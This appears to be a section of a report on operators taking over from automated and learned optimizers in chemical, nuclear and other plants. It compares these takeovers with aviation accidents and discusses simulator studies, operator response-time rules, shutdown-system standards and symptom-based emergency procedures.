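1. The controller that holds the pressure in a methanol tank fails, and the participant has to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a backup, which starts slowly, and reduce the pump power so that the tank does not lose pressure too fast.
3. A temperature controller in the heat recovery section fails, and many alarms go off at once. The control room cannot repair the fault, so the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating until the eighteenth minute, when a colleague outside should have fixed it.

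These scenarios include takeovers, which the researchers timed from the start of the fault until the participant switched the nitrogen valve or the cooling water from automatic to manual. But participants took over from an ordinary single-loop controller, while the AI only gave advice. Every group faced the same takeovers after the same automatic control, so comparing the groups shows which support helped, but not whether automation had made anyone worse at taking over.

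*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants without prioritised alarms reacted more slowly and opened more screens than they needed. In the third scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, and none of them did. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

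The AI's effect on awareness is less clear than its effect on workload. In the study with 47 participants, Abbas and colleagues report a gain in awareness in their abstract, but warn in their introduction that the system might reduce awareness and encourage overreliance. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, used the same simulator and also found better performance and lower workload, along with a possible loss of awareness as people came to depend on the advice. The lumberjack model predicts this pattern while automation works. It also predicts that performance will fall when the automation fails, but the experiments did not test this by taking the advice away.

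Many participants preferred the procedures on the screen to the AI, and some turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought that the two conflicted, and then stopped using the AI. Others skipped important steps while following its suggestions, or did not notice at first that it had made one. Operators can ignore advice and remain in control, but they lose that option when the software moves the valves itself.

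Other studies of advice have the same limit. Abbas and colleagues summarise one by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used software to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. The software cut their errors and decision time by about a quarter each, but the students did not have to resume control.

The Turin and Dublin researchers also tried to predict from the simulator's logs who would fail. Abbas and colleagues' predictions were 95.8% accurate, though on people doing the same few scenarios in the same simulator. Amazu and colleagues used data that a real plant could record without cameras or sensors on its operators, such as reaction times, alarms acknowledged and procedures opened. A company could also use those measures to study real takeovers, once it has decided which events in its logs count as takeovers.

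### Startle, surprise and the missing handover

No published study appears to have measured startle or surprise in control-room operators. Abbas and colleagues recorded heart rate and the electrical activity of the skin, both of which change when a person is startled, but they used them to assess workload. Mental effort changes the same signals, so the recordings alone could not distinguish a startled operator from one who was working hard.

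The scenarios would also have made surprise difficult to study. The fault always began 60 seconds after the start, and the participants had just trained for an hour to deal with faults, so they had every reason to expect one within minutes. They also had not sat through the uneventful hours that come before most real takeovers. In the surprise stall experiment, by comparison, pilots had to be misled before they were caught off guard.

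No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test a person taking over a plant from a learned controller. The closest experiment is still the one with the two novices at the simulated air separation plant.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on the simulators they already have. On the invented distillation column, for example, one group of operators could take over at the optimum and another at the usual operating point, and both would face the same change in the feed. If the operators at the optimum did worse, the difference would come from the state they inherited. A third group could drive the column to the optimum by hand, which would show how much of the difficulty came from inheriting a state they had not chosen.

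## Where does the comparison between cockpit and plant break down?

Engineers in the process industries have compared pilots with plant operators, mostly to warn their colleagues. In *Averting dangers of automated controls*, Lieberman draws on more than 50 years in refineries and finds the 737 MAX crashes familiar. He blames a faulty sensor and the pilots' poor understanding of how to disable the control loop that used it. He describes his own experience in 1975, when on his daily round he saw a local gauge reading 450 pounds per square inch on a tower whose relief valve should have opened at 320. A corrosion inhibitor had plugged both the relief valve and the connection through which the control system measured the pressure. The controller raised pressure by adding steam, and the high-pressure alarm used the same plugged connection. Lieberman switched the steam to manual and worked from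 the local gauge.

He now switches to manual whenever an instrument or control loop contradicts what he can observe in the plant. This rule works for a single loop with a false sensor, if the operator has a second reading to trust. It works less well for an optimizer, whose odd moves may be correct, as Google's unusually cold water was. It also would not have prevented the mistake he learned it from, because he was already directing the heating himself. In 1980 he trusted a badly installed thermometer that gave too low a temperature, and ignored an engineer who told him that parts of a furnace were glowing yellow. The repair took two weeks.

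In *A Driller's View of the Cross-over between Aviation and Drilling*, Thorogood (2014) draws lessons for oil well drilling from two airliner accidents. He treats Air France 447 as a warning about rare events and complex displays, and the 2009 Hudson River landing as encouragement, because automation left the crew free to concentrate on the problem after the aircraft hit geese. He groups aviation with process control, as well-instrumented activities that are usually steady and follow standard procedures worldwide, and separates both from drilling. Plants do resemble airliners in their instruments and long steady periods. But refineries have no equivalent of the procedures that airlines share, and more than half of the French plant accidents happened outside normal operation.

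Two other comparisons concern people more than machines. *Process Safety Aviation Series* (2018), a talk to American chemical engineers, likens pilots to plant managers, who must also lead a crew in an emergency. The comparison may help with leadership, but a plant manager seldom takes over the controls. Automation World's *Air France Flight 447 Automation Lessons for Manufacturers* (2012) argues that many plant operators are probably less prepared for alarms than the Air France pilots were, and cites a survey in which half the respondents' companies had no guiding approach to alarms. The survey supports the point about training, but the article's claim that wrong reactions to alarms caused the crash is too simple, since the pilot had begun to climb before the long stall warning.

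These comparisons mostly leave out the circumstances of a takeover. A plant operator usually has more time than a pilot, can often stop the process, and has a shutdown system that works independently of the controls. Pilots have a standard, practised response that works before anyone knows the cause, but many operators do not.

### How much time does the operator have?

If a variable drifts towards a limit at a steady rate, the time left is the distance to the limit divided by that rate. Suppose a vessel's outlet has closed while liquid flows in at 1 m³ a minute. With 12 m³ of free volume, the vessel overflows in 12 minutes. If an optimizer has been keeping the vessel fuller, perhaps to hold more stock, and has left only 3 m³ free, it overflows in 3 minutes. If the optimizer had also raised the inflow to 1.2 m³ a minute, the vessel would overflow in 2.5 minutes.

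The Asiana 214 crew had about 24 seconds between the speed falling below its target and the last moment at which they could probably have climbed clear. Even the fuller vessel gives its operator 3 minutes, but that is less than the Air France 447 crew had between the autopilot disconnecting and the impact. An optimizer can therefore use up most of the extra time that people expect a plant to provide.

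The operator has less than the full 3 minutes. PTQ (2025), a refining trade journal, divides the time before a hazard into the time until the shutdown system trips and the time that system then has to work. If the system closes the inlet when 2 m³ of free space remain, the operator of the emptier vessel has 10 minutes to prevent a shutdown, and the operator of the fuller one has 1.

Safety engineers have rules for when they may count on an operator's response. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, recommend allowing the operator no more than half of the total time before the hazard. That half should exceed 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and 10 minutes if somebody has to go out into the plant.

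| | 12 m³ free | 3 m³ free |
|---|---|---|
| Time until overflow | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Longest response allowed | 6 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Response from the control room (over 5 minutes) | Acceptable | Too little time |
| Response out in the plant (over 10 minutes) | Too little time | Too little time |

The rule implies that a control room response needs more than 10 m³ of free volume and a response outside needs more than 20 m³. An engineer could give the optimizer one of these figures as a limit, but would have to calculate it from the highest flow the optimizer might choose.

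Meeting the minimum does not make the operator reliable. Bridges and colleagues accept a failure rate of one in ten without further checks only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, clear instructions, no need for other people's help, and some sign that the action is working. Even the emptier vessel gives the operator less than 15 minutes, so its owner would need a calculation or results from timed drills. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, similarly limits the risk reduction ordinarily claimed for an alarm with an operator response to a factor of 10. A company that claims more has to meet the standard for shutdown systems.

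The optimizer can also make the alarm useless. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, advises companies to set a tank's alarm levels from the pumping rates and the operators' response times. In the example, an alarm set at 12 m³ free would stay lit whenever the optimizer ran the vessel with only 3 m³ free. Engineers might raise the alarm level to stop this, but operators would then lose the response time the alarm was meant to give them.

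Nuclear regulators want operators to have much more time to respond. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors, in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), to expect designs in which nobody has to act for about 30 minutes after the control room learns that a safety system is needed. International guidance gives 30 minutes as an example for control room actions and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. The European regulators' association also uses 30 minutes but counts from the start of the event.

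ONR based its figure on the assumption that people are most likely to err just after an event starts, when they are stressed and facing many alarms, not on the time operators need. The startle and surprise experiments support that assumption. ONR therefore wants designers to build safety systems large enough to work alone at first. It also expects operators to be unable to disable a safety system while it is responding correctly, as the crew at Three Mile Island in effect did by cutting the injection.

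Older plants may not meet this standard. *Item B-17*, a historical account by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes reactors of the 1970s that depended on early operator action. Some required operators to switch the emergency cooling to a different water supply after a pipe broke, and a larger break left them less time. Dividing distance by rate gives the time available there too. Under the current US standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), plants have to calculate and validate the time for such actions.

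ONR accepts shorter times for some simple jobs, such as driving a crane. The driver is already in control, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right action is always to stop. Few of those conditions hold for an operator taking over from an optimizer.

Some plant events happen too fast for an operator to take over. When too little gas flows through a large compressor, the flow can reverse within a second or so and keep reversing, a condition called surge. A fast controller handles this by opening a recycle valve, and an operator who takes over from the optimizer should leave that controller running. Thorogood makes a similar division in drilling, where decisions take from a fraction of a second to months, and assigns the fastest ones to machines.

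A runaway chemical reaction speeds up as it heats, so dividing the remaining temperature margin by the current heating rate overestimates the time left to act. Suppose cooling fails in a reactor that is 30°C below its limit, and the reactor starts warming at 1°C a minute. Division gives 30 minutes, but if the heating rate doubles with every 10°C, the time is (10/ln 2) × (1 − 2⁻³), or about 12.6 minutes. If an optimizer had been running the same reactor 10°C hotter, the reactor would start warming at 2°C a minute with only 20°C to go and would reach the limit in about 5.4 minutes, so losing a third of the margin would remove more than half of the time.

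### Can the operator stop the process?

An airline crew cannot stop in the air. The closest they can come is to abandon a landing and climb away, which the Asiana crew tried too late. Most plant operators can shut down without first understanding what the optimizer has done, which matters a great deal when it has just surprised them.

The main international standard for shutdown systems in process plants, IEC 61511, makes shutdown a dependable option. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) normally requires a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that does not rely on the shutdown system's computer. Once the system has put the process in a safe state, it must normally keep the process there until somebody resets the system. An operator therefore cannot accidentally cancel the shutdown in the way the Air France pilot repeatedly undid his own recovery from the stall.

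Operators may still hesitate, because stopping costs money and a false alarm is embarrassing. ONR tells inspectors that training should emphasise such decisions, since the commercial consequences put pressure on whoever makes them. At Milford Haven the company kept a unit running too long, and operators at ENEOS hesitated to stop even a controller.

Shutting down a plant gives operators time to think, but they must later restart it, and the Texas City accident began during a restart. During a restart, the optimizer is often off, operators do more by hand, and normally reliable readings may go out of range.

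Shutting down one unit can also disturb the others. PTQ describes a refinery project whose engineers tried to keep as much steam available as possible, because losing it could trigger a series of safety shutdowns across the site. IEC requires designers to identify states that are safe on their own but dangerous together, for example when several units release gas into the same flare. An operator who stops one unit correctly may still force operators of neighbouring units to take over from their automation.

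Some services have no safe stop. A water company can stop a pump for as long as its reservoirs last, but if the pipes lose pressure, dirty water can leak in and fire crews may have no supply. On a power grid, supply has to match demand continuously. One power station can disconnect because others make up the difference, but disconnecting them all would cause a blackout. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops, which is why the core at Three Mile Island still needed water. The servers in a data centre also keep heating the building, so Google's operators need another controller to fall back on.

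Operators of systems such as water networks are in much the same position as pilots, because they have to keep the system running while they find out what is wrong with it. A company with a learned optimizer on a water network cannot rely on shutting it down to recover from a bad takeover, as a chemical company sometimes can with a plant.

### Does the protection survive the fault?

Air France 447 had what engineers call a common cause failure. One fault removed the automation and, as Flight Safety Foundation notes, some of the protections. All of these depended on airspeed readings from three similar probes in the same ice.

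In plants, the IEC standard is meant to prevent a single failure from both upsetting the process and disabling the protection. Unless a company builds its ordinary control system to the shutdown standard, it must keep the control and shutdown systems separate enough that a control failure cannot stop the shutdown system from working. The two systems may share a sensor or valve only if an analysis shows an acceptable risk that its failure would upset the process and disable the protection at once. Designers also have to consider whether the same condition could defeat two layers of protection. The standard gives the example of material that plugs both the relief valves and the sensors, which happened on Lieberman's tower in 1975.

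Keeping the control and shutdown systems separate can make them much less likely to fail together. IEC does not let designers assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Suppose the control system fails at that rate and the shutdown system fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together about once in 1,140 years. If instead one shared sensor causes a tenth of the control failures and always disables the shutdown system as well, about 11 of every 100 control failures go unprotected, 10 because of the sensor and about one by chance. Both systems then fail together about once in 105 years, almost eleven times as often.

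Aircraft designers could not simply copy this arrangement. A shutdown system can respond to doubtful data by stopping the process, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Protection that kept acting on false readings could do harm, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX, so it was reasonable for the Air France computers to drop protections that relied on unreliable speed readings. Even the stall warning relied partly on those readings.

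The plant's advantage also depends on maintenance. In 2005, two level instruments failed on a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, so neither the alarm nor the overfill protection worked, according to JRC, the European Commission's research centre. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded.

Suppliers have also been bringing control and shutdown systems closer together. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes four arrangements. In the oldest, the two systems are not connected. In the second, they have a simple data link, and in the third, they share a network and often engineering tools. In the fourth, both run in the same controller. The association, an industry group, reported that shared networks were becoming more common, while shared controllers were still rare and made independence harder to demonstrate.

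Separation also lets engineers retrain an optimizer or change other ordinary controls without touching the shutdown system, the plant's last defence. They change the ordinary controls much more often than the shutdown system. In 2003, IEC went further for general-purpose industrial controllers adapted for medium-integrity shutdown duty, requiring an assessment showing that the system did not use artificial intelligence. The second edition, IEC (2016), is still meant to ensure that companies can trust a shutdown system to keep the process safe.

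But a shutdown system with its own sensors and valves still depends on the state of the process. Suppose the vessel's inlet valve takes 90 seconds to close and, conservatively, that the full flow continues until it is shut. At 60 m³ an hour, 1.5 m³ enters after the trip, which fits in the 2 m³ of space left in the vessel. If an optimizer has raised the flow to 90 m³ an hour, 2.25 m³ enters and the vessel overflows, although every device worked. Engineers therefore have to check the trip settings against every operating point the optimizer may choose.

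Shutdown systems also do not help in most bad takeovers, because they are designed to prevent injury, explosions and serious releases. The accident at Nanjing was costly but did not reach a limit set to prevent such harm.

### What can the operator do before understanding the problem?

Pilots who lose their airspeed readings can set a known nose angle and thrust and stay safe while they look for the cause. Nuclear operators gained a similar fallback after Three Mile Island. Until then, their procedures required them to diagnose the accident before they could tell which steps to follow (Lochbaum, 2016, *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*). Even a correct diagnosis did not help much if the equipment named in the procedure was broken.

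The newer procedures start from symptoms. Operators check a few conditions that keep a reactor safe, such as whether water covers the core and whether heat is leaving it, and they act on any unsafe reading, whatever its cause. Temperature and pressure together show whether the water is close to boiling. At Three Mile Island, a crew following such a procedure would have had a reason to keep adding water even though the pressurizer level was rising.

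Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, in *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, describe how the Point Lepreau nuclear station in Canada kept both approaches. If operators recognise the cause of an upset and have a procedure for it, they use that procedure. A second set covers upsets in which critical readings have gone outside their defined ranges. Operators can therefore use a correct diagnosis when they have one, but safety does not depend on it.

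Symptoms can mislead too. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a US technical report, says the new approach could work well in theory, but warns that different accidents can look the same when operators concentrate on a few safety functions. People may also not use a default when they have one. None of the thirteen crews who lost their airspeed readings before Air France 447 appears to have carried out the drill.

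Chemical plants have a partial equivalent in troubleshooting guides. Bridges and colleagues recommend one for every alarm that depends on an operator's response. Each guide covers the immediate action, how to tell whether the alarm is real, how to find and fix the cause, and how to work around the problem. They also recommend that each operator practise the response, which in one of their examples happens once a year. The guides draw on the causes engineers list in a hazard study, so parts of them resemble the old nuclear procedures, although they put the immediate action first.

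Bridges and his colleagues call them guides because engineers can rarely predict the state of the process when an operator needs one. Process Improvement Institute (2011), their consultancy, had made the same point about alarms, and added that other tasks are almost always under way when an alarm sounds. An optimizer makes this problem worse because engineers usually write a guide for the plant's familiar operating range, and the right action there may be wrong at the operating point the optimizer has chosen, as adding reflux was on the invented column.

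Cutting the feed is a good default for that column because it moves it away from both limits, whatever the starting point. The operator does not need to know which limit is active or why the optimizer chose that operating point. Cutting the feed works even when the feed has become harder to separate, because at 90 tonnes an hour the optimizer's reflux of about 43 is enough again.

Other plants may have no such default move. Cutting the feed too far can leave a real column with too little vapour to hold the liquid on its trays, and a neighbouring unit may depend on the column's heat. In a plant with many linked limits, moving away from one limit may bring the plant closer to another. Engineers could test a proposed default in a simulator, starting from the operating points the optimizer uses. If no default works from all of those points, the operator has to diagnose the problem or shut down.

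Operators who take over from a learned optimizer seem to have less to fall back on than pilots do. The companies behind the ENEOS column do not describe a drill for steadying the column after a takeover. Freezing the last set points, the apparent default, is safe only while conditions stay the same.

### Standard aircraft and one-off plants

Pilots can have a standard default partly because aircraft are standard. Every A330 of a given version flies in much the same way, so the manufacturer can calculate one set of nose angles and thrust settings, and airlines can teach it in simulators that closely match the aircraft. Investigators could also compare Air France 447 with similar events. Few chemical plants are alike enough for their owners to share a procedure, and few sites in the old British survey had a simulator.

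Nuclear power is closer to aviation in this respect. European regulators expect control room staff to use a full-scope simulator to practise any action the design requires in the first 30 minutes. But lessons can still fail to spread between plants with similar equipment, as happened between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island.

A learned optimizer makes a plant even less standard, because retraining can change the plant's operating point without anyone changing the equipment. But training such an optimizer often requires a simulator, as it did at ENEOS, so some plants may have one for the first time. For operator training, the simulator would need realistic controls and would have to behave correctly away from the optimum, where operators will take the plant after a takeover.

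A plant operator may also run the same unit for years and learn how it sounds, which gauges stick and how it behaves on a hot afternoon, an advantage that standardisation cannot give pilots. That knowledge is most reliable around the operating points where operators have run the plant themselves, which may not include the one the optimizer selects.
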